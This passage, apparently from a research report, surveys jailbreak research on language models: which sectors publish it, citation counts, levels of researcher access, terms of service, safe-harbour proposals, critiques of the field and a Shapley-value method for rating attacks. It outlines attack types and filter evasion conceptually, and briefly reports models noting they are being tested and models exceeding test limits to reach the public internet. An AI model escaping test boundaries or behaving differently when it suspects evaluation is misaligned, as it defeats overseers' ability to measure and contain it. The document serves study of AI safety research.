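| All generative AI papers, fractional | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers, fractional | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

Fractional counting raises the companies' share here because it removes the credit for co-authors outside the 11 institutions. It cuts the universities' total by 45% and the companies' by 33%, evidently because the university papers had more outside co-authors.

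These percentages don't measure each sector's share of the whole field, because the five companies include most of the leading American developers, while the six universities are a small fraction of those that publish on AI safety. Including the other universities would lower the companies' share, and including security firms, start-ups and Chinese technology companies would raise it again, but almost certainly by less.

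The results also depend on how Strauss and colleagues assign authors with several employers. They count each author for only one employer and give priority to the 11 institutions in the comparison. Under this rule, three of the suffix search paper's six authors count for Carnegie Mellon and two for Google DeepMind, while the remaining author, from the Center for AI Safety, falls outside the comparison. Splitting authors between their employers would give universities the equivalent of two authors.

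The study counts research posts on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites as papers, but it did not search university websites or Meta's in the same way. It leaves out system cards and has no separate figure for jailbreaks. Its eight categories put adversarial attacks under "privacy and security" and testing for flaws under "testing and evaluation", so a jailbreak paper could be in either.

Comparisons within the sample are more reliable. The companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their published papers to safety than the universities did, about 17% compared with 12%. Companies wrote 37% of the safety papers but only 30% of the generative AI papers overall.

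### Who gets cited

Companies do much better on citations. In the sample of 11 institutions, their generative AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. For safety research alone, Strauss and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. After allowing for subject, they found that a company paper had roughly 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

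Average citations per paper vary widely between companies. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131, but Microsoft's averaged 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. A few very famous papers also greatly affect the figures. The dataset accidentally omits the citations of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, about 13,000, which would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three quarters.

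Across a wider set of organisations, companies don't consistently get more citations than universities. According to ETO, the research-tracking project at Georgetown, Microsoft's AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged about 100 citations, compared with 90 for Carnegie Mellon, 84 for Berkeley, 59 for Amazon and 45 for IBM. Only a few AI developers seem to have a large citation advantage, so a security firm shouldn't expect the same for a jailbreak paper.

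A company can also fund a university paper that has no company employees among its authors. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) sorts papers by the funding they acknowledge and finds that those funded by large technology companies are more influential. A count by authors' employers would still list many such papers as purely academic.

The best clue for jailbreaks specifically is the Palo Alto Networks collection, in which more papers mention suffix search than any other attack. Researchers from more than one sector wrote the paper that introduced suffix search, so the jailbreak literature's most common point of reference can't be credited to universities or companies alone.

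### The field worldwide, and China's part in it

ETO covers far more than 11 institutions. It found 11,829 English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author. These were 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. The ten most prolific companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Tencent, had authors on a combined 1,787 articles, or about 3% of the total. This figure counts any article involving two of the companies twice.

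ETO's 3% and the previous study's 33% both count AI safety research with at least one company author, but the 3% is a share of an estimated worldwide total of articles, while the 33% is a share of the output of 11 chosen institutions. Even Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley together account for no more than 1,955 of ETO's articles, or 3.5%. The 3% is too low for industry as a whole because it counts only the top ten companies and some articles lack information about employers. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't among the ten, although they publish some of the most influential work. ETO's articles also cover much more than language models.

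ETO's figures also show how much a sample of American universities leaves out. Authors in China contributed to 12% of the articles, and China's annual output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. Carnegie Mellon ranks first in the world with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. In a smaller set of highly cited articles, Tsinghua ranks first with 145. China's share of that set is 16%, and the American share is 30%.

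Chinese companies also publish on AI safety. Tencent had authors on 162 articles, Alibaba on 125 and Baidu on 76, compared with 124 for Meta. A comparison of only Western companies and Western universities therefore leaves out contributors in both sectors.

ETO doesn't report figures for jailbreak papers, but China's share is unlikely to be much below its 12% share of AI safety articles. Two of the largest recent comparisons of attacks, Xu and colleagues' study and Jailbreak Foundry, came from Shanghai. China's share of jailbreak papers could easily be higher than 12%, because ETO's count starts in 2019, when China produced far fewer AI safety articles than it does now.

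### AI research at large

Whether companies are unusually active in safety research depends on how much they publish on AI in general. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected every preprint in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 2021 to 2025, about 127,000 papers. They looked up the authors' institutions and used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each paper as academic, industry or mixed. For papers the model could not classify, they ran it again using the authors' email addresses.

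More than a third of the 2025 papers still had no label. The researchers read 50 random unlabelled papers from each year and divided the rest in the same proportions. The table shows their results beside those of Röttger and colleagues.

| Collection | Academic only | Mixed | Industry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI preprints, 2021 | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| AI preprints, 2025 | 64% | 28% | 9% |
| Open safety datasets, 2018–2024 | 48% | 31% | 21% |

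The number of AI preprints more than tripled over those years, but each sector's share hardly changed. Company teams produced 30 of the 144 safety datasets. At the 9% share in the general figures, they would have produced about 13, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. This fits the finding from the 11 institutions that companies lean towards safety research.

The two collections aren't exactly comparable, because Röttger and colleagues group nonprofits with universities, whereas Maganur and Kejriwal have no nonprofit category and treat government email addresses as academic. They also read only 50 papers for 2025 in their hand check, so sampling error alone could put the mixed share for that year off by nearly five percentage points.

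Attack papers probably don't follow the pattern of safety datasets. Companies have an advantage in collecting data because they can pay hundreds of crowdworkers, as Anthropic did in 2022. Attacks like PAIR and TAP cost at most a few dollars per request and required only access that a student could buy. If low costs draw in academics, universities should have a larger share of jailbreak papers than of safety datasets, perhaps close to their share of AI research in general. About two thirds of jailbreak papers would then be purely academic, and about a third would have a company author. This estimate relies on an analogy, and a count of the papers could show that it is wrong.

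### How often the sectors write together

The any-author, first-author and fractional counting rules can give different shares only when some papers have authors from more than one sector, so the choice of rule matters most where such papers are common.

Maganur and Kejriwal compared the number of mixed papers, those with authors from both sectors, with the number that random teams would produce. If a quarter of all authors worked in industry and teams of five formed at random, 76% of papers would be mixed (1 − 0.75⁵ − 0.25⁵). They did this calculation with the actual team sizes and their estimate of the mix of authors, then divided the observed share of mixed papers by the expected share. A ratio of 1 would mean that employers made no difference to who wrote with whom. After they assigned the unlabelled papers, the monthly ratio was typically between 0.33 and 0.47.

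Mixed papers are therefore less than half as common as they would be by chance. Maganur and Kejriwal interpret this as a deepening divide, possibly because companies own the most powerful computers. But people usually write with nearby colleagues, so mixed papers would probably be much rarer than chance would predict in any field with two kinds of employer. The lack of a clear trend over five years is also evidence against a deepening divide.

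*What holds AI safety together?* looks at the same question for well-known safety papers. Social science PhD students at Columbia University collected 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting with landmark works and checking their choices against reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities collaborated more with other well-connected institutions.

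The students also measured whether institutions prefer to co-author with others of the same type. The score was 0.087, where 0 would mean no preference and 1 would mean that they never wrote with another type. The sectors therefore mix fairly freely in this collection, whereas Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little" co-authorship between their companies and universities. The difference probably comes from which papers each collection includes, since landmark papers often involve several institutions and routine ones need not.

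Much of the contact between sectors comes through researchers who change affiliation. Fewer than 10% of the authors in the network had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors ranked by how much they link otherwise separate groups. Most had changed sector in mid-career.

One reader of the study pointed out that nonprofit fellowship programmes pair newcomers with mentors from universities and companies, and that fellows may list their university as their employer even if the programme paid for the work. The students agreed that this could make universities look more central than they are. A count of jailbreak papers would have the same problem, and the papers' first pages alone would not be enough to correct it.

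### Five well-known works under different rules

The three attack papers (suffix search, PAIR and TAP) and two benchmarks (HarmBench and JailbreakBench) discussed earlier, all from 2023 and early 2024, show how the counting rules affect each sector's share of jailbreak research. The table assigns their authors to the same sectors as before but gives each work equal weight.

| Sector | Works with at least one author | Share of authorship | Works by that sector alone |
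|---|---|---|---|
| University | 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 |
| Nonprofit | 2 of 5 | 15% | 0 |
| Frontier developer | 2 of 5 | 8% | 0 |
| Other company | 4 of 5 | 18% | 0 |

Universities had authors on all five works. Companies of all kinds had authors on four (80%) but account for 26% of the authorship. Frontier developers had authors on two (40%) and account for 8% of the authorship, and none of the first authors worked for them. Accurate counts of the works with at least one author from each sector could therefore be used to argue that either industry or universities dominate jailbreak research.

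The five works span about nine months, and two are benchmarks. Well-known papers may also have more mixed teams than obscure ones. Moving even one author to another sector changes the figures noticeably. The suffix search paper originally had four authors, and without the two added from Google DeepMind, the frontier developers' share of authorship would fall from 8% to about 1%.

### What a proper count would need

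Jailbreak Foundry has a longer list of attacks, which were not chosen for their fame. Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks from 26 papers, of which four are from 2023, six from 2024 and 16 from 2025. The list gives authors' names but not their employers, so counting the papers by sector would require opening each one.

Such a count would still leave out attacks that need a model's gradients, such as suffix search, and attacks that use images or sound. It would also leave out companies that test only on private requests, because the list covers only papers that used standard ones. This probably tilts the list towards universities. And 26 papers are too few for a precise answer. If half of them were purely academic, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points either way, even if the papers were a random sample.

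The 932 papers in the Palo Alto Networks collection would be a much better source, and Iyer and colleagues have published the full list. A random sample of 200 would give each sector's share to within about seven percentage points. One person could collect the authors' employers from the papers' first pages in a few days. They would also need to record each author's position in the author list and any second employer, so that others could apply their own rule for assigning papers to sectors.

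Software could also label all 932 papers for about 15 cents, at the rate Maganur and Kejriwal paid to classify their 127,000 papers ($19.62 in total). Their method agreed with human checks 93% of the time on a test of 100 papers. Its main weakness was missing information about employers, but with only 932 papers, someone could take this from the papers themselves.

Until someone does this, we can only estimate frontier developers' share roughly, by combining two existing counts. Delaney and colleagues found ten robustness papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 31 months. At that pace, the three companies would have produced about 13 papers in the roughly 40 months covered by the Palo Alto Networks collection, or 1.4% of its 932 papers. Adding all the papers they classed as safety evaluations would raise the share to 2.6%, and if the companies had also doubled their pace, it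 would be about 5%.

The true figure could be lower, because the two studies define their subjects differently and some of the ten papers concern accidents rather than attacks. It would be higher under the any-author rule, since company researchers also join papers that others lead. But the three companies would have had to publish nearly eight attack papers a month since early 2023 to lead a third of the literature, which is how the 33% from the 11-institution study might be read.

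## What access do outside researchers need, and do they still have it?

Most people who write jailbreak papers work outside the companies whose models they attack, so their research depends on what those companies let them do. With an API account, they can run most published attacks but can rarely explain why an attack failed. In 2026, ordinary accounts also did not always include the most capable models.

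### What each level of access allows

| Level | What the researcher gets | Robustness studies it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The finished product, one conversation at a time | Handwritten jailbreaks, tried on the product that customers use |
| API | Automated messages and answers | Thousands of attempts, including attacks that a second model writes and revises |
| API with probabilities | Also the model's scores for the likeliest next tokens | Searches guided by how close a failed attempt came |
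| Fine-tuning | A private copy that the customer can train further | Tests of whether extra training removes refusals |
| Open weights | All the parameters | Gradient attacks, study of the signals behind a refusal, exact repetition |
| Internal checkpoints | Unreleased versions saved during training | Comparison of robustness before and after safety training |

Without token probabilities, researchers usually can't tell two failed attacks apart, because both end in a refusal. If the API shows that one wording raised the chance of a cooperative opening from 0.1% to 2%, they can refine that wording. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early 2024 OpenAI's API gave scores for the five most likely tokens. Two of the paper's 23 authors, Patrick Chao and Alexander Robey, had helped create PAIR.

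Fine-tuning through an API is a less obvious form of access. The company keeps the weights on its own computers and trains a copy of the model on examples the customer supplies. Longpre and colleagues cite three 2023 papers in which researchers used such services to remove a model's safety training without the platform detecting it.

Deeper access to a model does not always include the shallower kinds. Researchers who download Llama can inspect every parameter but learn nothing about the filters around Meta's own chat product. Those who use the chat product can test the whole system but cannot see its separate layers. Longpre and colleagues describe this as a choice for researchers, who would rather attack products with millions of users but need a model that stays the same, a view of its internal signals, and a copy from before safety training for comparison to do rigorous work. Companies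 rarely provide any of these for a closed model.

A few organisations get more access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The reasoning is useful because it sometimes includes a remark that the conversation looks like a test. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whose reasoning included such remarks during evaluations. A model might refuse a well-known benchmark request partly because it recognises the benchmark, and a researcher who sees only the refusal would count it as robustness.

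### Why closed products are hard to study

When a commercial product blocks an attack, an outsider usually can't tell which part of it did the blocking. Longpre and colleagues list three possibilities: a filter caught the message, the model declined, or the interface cut off the answer. A published attack success rate of 5% could arise in at least two ways. The model might comply with half of the attempts while the filters stop 90% of those answers (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), or it might comply with only 5% while the filters stop nothing. Finding a way round the filters would raise the success rate to 50% in the first case but leave it at 5% in the second.

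Account monitoring also makes it harder for outside researchers to measure how often attacks succeed. Anthropic combines automated detection with human review to enforce its rules once a model is on sale, so the result of an attempt can depend on what the same account did earlier. For example, the 200th attack may fail because of the previous 199. The usual statistics for a success rate assume that attempts are independent, and outside researchers can't check that assumption.

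OpenAI advises third-party evaluators to report the safeguard configuration they tested, their method of attack, and the effort they allowed. The advice suits contractors, because the company can tell them which safeguards are on, but a university group with an ordinary API key can often report little about what it tested beyond the model's name and the date.

The product can also change halfway through a study. If a group tests one attack on Monday and another on Thursday, a new filter on Wednesday would make the second attack look weaker. Alternating the two attacks and repeating an old one as a control helps a good deal with comparisons within a study, but not with repeating the study a year later, after the company has retired the model.

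A developer could fix part of the problem with little effort by returning a label with each blocked request to show which layer blocked it. The label would also help attackers decide where to concentrate, but the developer could restrict it to known researchers' accounts. For jailbreak studies, it might be more useful than access to internal checkpoints.

### Terms of service and secrecy

Paying for an account doesn't give researchers permission to attack the model. Longpre and colleagues reviewed companies' rules in early 2024 and found that jailbreaking violated the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as it stood in November 2026, forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The company may slow, suspend or close an account it suspects of a violation, and a banned user may not open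 another. Triggering a filter is not in itself a violation, which protects people who do so by accident. OpenAI's terms for education users also forbid bypassing its "safety mitigations".

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes image generators, did so most often. In their one detailed example, an artist showed that Midjourney's software had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without explanation. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Longpre and colleagues kept most of the other cases confidential to protect the researchers, so readers can't judge how many involved jailbreaks.

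They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, and papers attacking commercial models keep appearing, which suggests that companies usually tolerate this work. Still, a single suspension could halt every project at a laboratory that relies entirely on one company's API.

Researchers could also be sued, though this is a more remote danger. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted material. It is unsettled whether a jailbreak falls under either law. The legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from older security research and from OpenAI's dispute with the *New York Times*, in which the company alleged that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. In 2022 the US Department of Justice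 announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but this policy does not prevent private lawsuits. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, noted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it does not necessarily extend to all AI research either.

Invited testers have permission, but they usually give up some control over what they publish, as entrants to OpenAI's biology bounties do. OpenAI also keeps a network of vetted red teamers and chooses which of them to call on, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's rules for reporting ordinary security flaws are less restrictive. According to CyberScoop, the company accepts a researcher's right to publish and asks to coordinate the timing.

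### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who researches a model's flaws in good faith and follows the company's disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts.

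Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain legal protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what people did, and a court could examine that afterwards. A person who sold a working jailbreak would have no protection. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, a power that both Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves.

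That answer works less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide within hours whether to cut off a suspicious account. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, give them traceable API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Companies unwilling to do this could instead offer a prompt, independent appeal. Sponsorship has a precedent, since the University of Michigan has acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But sponsorship would suit established laboratories much better than hobbyists, and a company could still undermine it by accepting only a few sponsors.

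Longpre and other researchers followed this in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which deals with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes broad enough to accept those reports, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer it might concern. The centre would suit jailbreaks well, because one technique often works on several companies' models and the person who finds it may have nowhere to report it.

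### What developers had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. In its bounty rules from that July, OpenAI promised to protect research on model issues that followed the policy. But it excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty and directs researchers to private campaigns, which they must apply to join.

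Anthropic still requires researchers to get authorisation in advance. Its usage policy is unclear on whether the invitation to report Fable 5 jailbreaks also authorises researchers to look for them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI leave jailbreaks out of their reporting programmes. They might not punish a researcher for jailbreaking their models, but they haven't promised not to.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That still appears to be true of all five companies. The newest attempt to provide such protection is a voluntary safe harbour for AI research, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January. A company that signs up promises not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. CyberScoop's report on the launch named no frontier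 developer that had joined, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control of their own programmes.

### Restricted models and selected researchers

Until 2026, outsiders could usually test a leading model once it went on sale. That year Anthropic limited its Mythos models to vetted users, and a US government order in June made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety. Governments, and not only companies, can therefore now interrupt outside researchers' experiments.

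Meanwhile, the companies have opened or continued several schemes for people they select.

| Scheme | Who can take part | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI) | Selected academics, 10,000 at first | Free use of models |
| Red Teaming Network (OpenAI) | Applicants whom OpenAI vets | Occasional testing commissions |
| Biology bounties (OpenAI) | Approved applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | A chance at a prize |
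| Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs (Anthropic) | Applicants who meet each programme's criteria | Adjusted safeguards for work in those fields |
| Embedded assessments (OpenAI) | Four organisations | Some internal models, records and staff time |

The academic scheme is by far the largest. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reported its launch in July. It lowers the cost of research, but if members have to accept terms like those for education users, it gives them no new right to jailbreak models. Anthropic's verification programmes help biologists whose legitimate questions trigger the filters, but an account with adjusted safeguards is unsuitable for testing the normal ones. OpenAI's earlier scheme, *Early access for safety testing*, came closer to what attack researchers need because it let safety and security researchers apply to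 test the next models before release.

Embedded assessments offer the deepest access. In September 2026, leaders of frontier developers committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first participants as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which is a university. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings.

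Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, described the terms of its access to OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests. They will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their report. But Transluce may disclose what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

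Apollo Research has sent six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its post *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of evaluators, but concluded that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Huo (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the pledge in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

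These terms are better than the secrecy agreements for OpenAI's bounties, since readers will at least learn what the evaluators could not check. They do little for jailbreak research, because the pilot concentrates on how models behave during training and internal use. That work requires checkpoints, which studies of a finished product's safeguards often don't need.

### The arguments over restriction

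Developers have a stronger case for restricting access than they did in 2023, because a successful jailbreak can now do much more damage. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, in some cases for under $50 a run. Developers can't easily tell whether an account sending hundreds of attacks on such a model's safeguards belongs to a doctoral student or a criminal gang.

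Even trusted testers can have accidents. OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of external cybersecurity tests and reached the public internet. One happened during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The models had reduced safeguards, so little can be inferred about ordinary use, but the incidents are a good reason to limit who can run a model without its normal protections and to check the test environment first.

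Researchers argue that terms of service mainly restrain honest people, since criminals ignore them. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delayed projects, chose harmless topics over important ones, or showed their findings only to friends. They also report a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helps with getting access. A company that picks its own examiners can favour sympathetic ones without meaning to. The evidence from Longpre and colleagues comes from informal conversations among people in the field, and they acknowledge that it excludes anyone the rules deterred entirely. It shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

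The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The risks that developers describe justify restricting Mythos and models with reduced safeguards, but not a general ban on attacking products already on sale, because anyone with bad intentions can buy the same account. For those products, a safe harbour with a duty to report would probably place little burden on the companies and bring them more reports.

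### Whether access is narrowing

Access has widened for the few organisations that developers invite, since evaluators have now worked with internal models and raw reasoning at four companies. Everyone else can still use APIs for the kind of black-box study that produced the jailbreak method PAIR, and can now test far more capable products. But outsiders can no longer be sure of testing the strongest model as soon as it exists.

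Open weights make up for some of this. Researchers who have downloaded a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba can keep using their copy even if the developer or a government withdraws the original. The developer also can't cut off their access to that copy under its terms of service, although the licence may still impose conditions. These models are far stronger than Vicuna and Llama 2 were in 2023. For basic questions, such as how a model represents refusal internally, university groups are better equipped than they were when the field began.

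Open models are a much poorer guide to the best-defended products, which often withstand attacks that work on open ones. The Future of Life Institute gives DeepSeek an F overall and Alibaba Cloud a D-, compared with Anthropic's C+, and notes that neither Chinese company has published a full safety framework. Access is therefore narrowing relative to the frontier, even though outsiders can study a growing amount overall.

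Outside researchers can partly make up for the access they lack by building their own layered product. They can put filters around an open Qwen model and switch each one on and off to measure exactly what it stops. But they don't have the account monitoring that a large developer runs, or traffic from hundreds of millions of users to test it on.

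## Do paper counts show what each sector contributes?

Universities probably write most jailbreak papers, while frontier developers lead only a few per cent of them. These shares reflect each sector's contribution to progress only if the average paper from each sector does about the same amount of good. Some of the field's best-known researchers think many jailbreak papers do very little good, and a lot of useful work never becomes a paper.

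### A contest for higher success rates

Javier Rando, who has since moved from ETH Zurich to Anthropic, criticised his own field in a 2025 post for ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a large machine-learning conference. He wrote that academics had turned jailbreaks into "a new sort of ImageNet competition", after the contest in which teams tried to label photographs slightly more accurately than each other. He said the typical paper takes a model already known to be vulnerable to a method and shows that a variation works 5% more often. In his most common example, role-play, researchers have known for years that a fictional setting can get a model to comply, and they keep inventing new settings.

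Rando wants the main conferences to raise their standard for jailbreak papers, requiring each to break a defence that its creators claim is robust or to examine a new kind of system, such as an agent. A small change that gets an old attack past a patch would not qualify, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

He also points out that evaluators still tested robustness with the original suffix search from 2023 and ignored its slightly better successors. The original attack did remain the field's most common reference point, but evaluators may have ignored the newer ones either because they added nothing, as Rando thinks, or because the old one was convenient and easy to beat. Since a simple filter stops most suffixes, withstanding them is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

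The scores in this contest may not show which attack is better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a medical trial that sets three-year survival on an old treatment against two-year survival on a new one. That comparison would be invalid, and jailbreak researchers make a similar one when they give one attack a single try at each request and count the best of many tries for another. An attack that works on 10% of tries would score 88% if it had 20 independent tries at each request (1 − 0.9²⁰). A difference like this can easily produce a lead of five percentage points. Chouldechova, Cooper and their four colleagues all work at Microsoft, whose red team had its own reasons to want comparable numbers.

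Some colleagues told Rando that even incremental work is valuable because it brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought these researchers should work on more promising problems when they could. Neither side has data on this. The colleagues' point is plausible, since a student who writes a minor paper on role-play jailbreaks may learn enough to write a much better one later. If so, the main contribution of many academic jailbreak papers is to train researchers, whom companies may then hire.

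### Why progress is harder to measure than it was with images

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the criticism further in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a paper at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Of the four authors, Rando and Nicholas Carlini work at Anthropic, and Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr are at ETH Zurich. They argue that a decade of research on image classifiers produced few robust defences even though the problem was simple, and that moving to language models has made matters worse in three ways.

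The problems are less clearly defined for chat models than they were for image classifiers. Researchers who attacked image classifiers agreed on a limit, such as changing no pixel by more than 8 steps out of 255, and an attack succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. There is no such agreement for chat models. If a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful output, but this reveals nothing about its weaknesses.

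They are also harder to solve. Developers could train image classifiers against strong attacks generated by programs. With language models, human experts have usually found better attacks than programs have, so developers train mostly against attacks they already know. Programs may be catching up. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced in February 2026, automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

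Finally, results are harder to evaluate when a developer filters out harmful answers with a model similar to the one a researcher uses to judge whether attacks succeeded. The filter will remove almost every answer that the judge would have counted as a success, so the defence gets a nearly perfect score even if both models miss the same harmful answers.

The paper's title is stronger than its text. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones, but they see hardly any improvement in stopping the best attack rather than an average one. They also discuss a more optimistic reading, in which the field looks worse only because it now works on the real problem. On this reading, tiny pixel changes were always a toy version of security, and researchers could invent toy versions of jailbreaking too, for example by limiting attackers to a prefix of fixed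 length.

Rando and colleagues think a paper should state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. They would welcome some of those toy problems, because they think papers with the second aim should tackle small, exact problems on which progress is measurable. A count by sector combines both kinds of paper, so it can't show whether a sector does very well at one and badly at the other.

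### Products that take longer to break

Some commercial products have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert about 40 times as long on the newer system. Xander Davies of AISI's red team appears to describe the same pair in a talk (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*) and gives the times as about ten minutes and more than seven hours.

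The ratio exaggerates the change a little. AISI's team broke the older system with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing it. Still, withstanding well-known attacks makes a product safer.

The improvement is also uneven. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Some of the latest models from different companies took about half an hour, and others about five hours. His team had broken every system it tried.

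Davies credits the improvement to the companies' targeted spending on classifiers and extra training, and sees little evidence that models become robust simply by becoming more intelligent. In a contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, the more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Rando took a largely similar view when colleagues told him that the field was making progress. He accepted that systems were becoming more robust in practice, but attributed most of the gain to closed products with many components. He thought these products were important for protecting users, but warned that attackers had found some way to break all of them and that outsiders find it harder to evaluate or learn from a closed system.

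A few companies have made good progress since 2024 in making dangerous help harder to get from language models, although they published only a small share of the papers. No sector has come close to knowing how to build a model that no attacker can break, however much it has published.

### How useful an attack is to defenders

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, July 2026), from ShanghaiTech and Zhejiang universities, tries to measure the value of an attack more directly. It rates attacks by how much safer a model becomes when defenders use them as data.

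In an invented example, a developer knows three attacks. On the undefended model, attack A succeeds with 70% of harmful requests, B with 60% and C with 5%. The developer trains copies of the model, each to refuse a different combination of the three attacks, then measures how many new attacks each copy resists.

| Attacks used in training | New attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A | 50% |
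| B | 50% |
| C | 60% |
| A and B | 50% |
| A and C | 90% |
| B and C | 90% |
| A, B and C | 90% |

A and B exploit the same weakness, so a developer who has trained on one gains nothing from the other. To divide the credit fairly, the method adds the attacks in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it is added. Economists call this average the Shapley value. C always contributes 40 points. A contributes 30 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so it averages 15, as does B. The three values add up to 70 points, the whole improvement.

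Attack C has a very low success rate, but it is more useful to the defender than A and B together. A developer with room for only two attacks should choose C and either A or B, even though A and B have the higher success rates.

The number of combinations grows very quickly as attacks are added, so Zhou and colleagues trained a second model to predict the results for untested combinations. But when they compared usefulness with success rates, they used a simpler measure of usefulness, which was how much safer the model became with examples of one type of attack alone. They tested ten types on a small Llama 3 model and put the examples into its prompt instead of retraining it.

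The rankings by success rate and by usefulness were only weakly correlated, at 0.215, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Suffix attacks had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh by usefulness. Role-play ranked second by usefulness even though it never succeeded against the undefended model.

This evidence is only suggestive. The usefulness scores were close together (0.904 for the best type and 0.846 for suffixes, in seventh place), so a small change in the test could reorder them. With only ten types, the measured correlation of 0.215 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7.

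Another of their experiments, on the model Ministral 3, gave mixed results. The score here combined resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless questions.

| How the attacks were chosen | Safety score with two attacks | Safety score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five draws) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Highest success rates | 0.57 | 0.86 |
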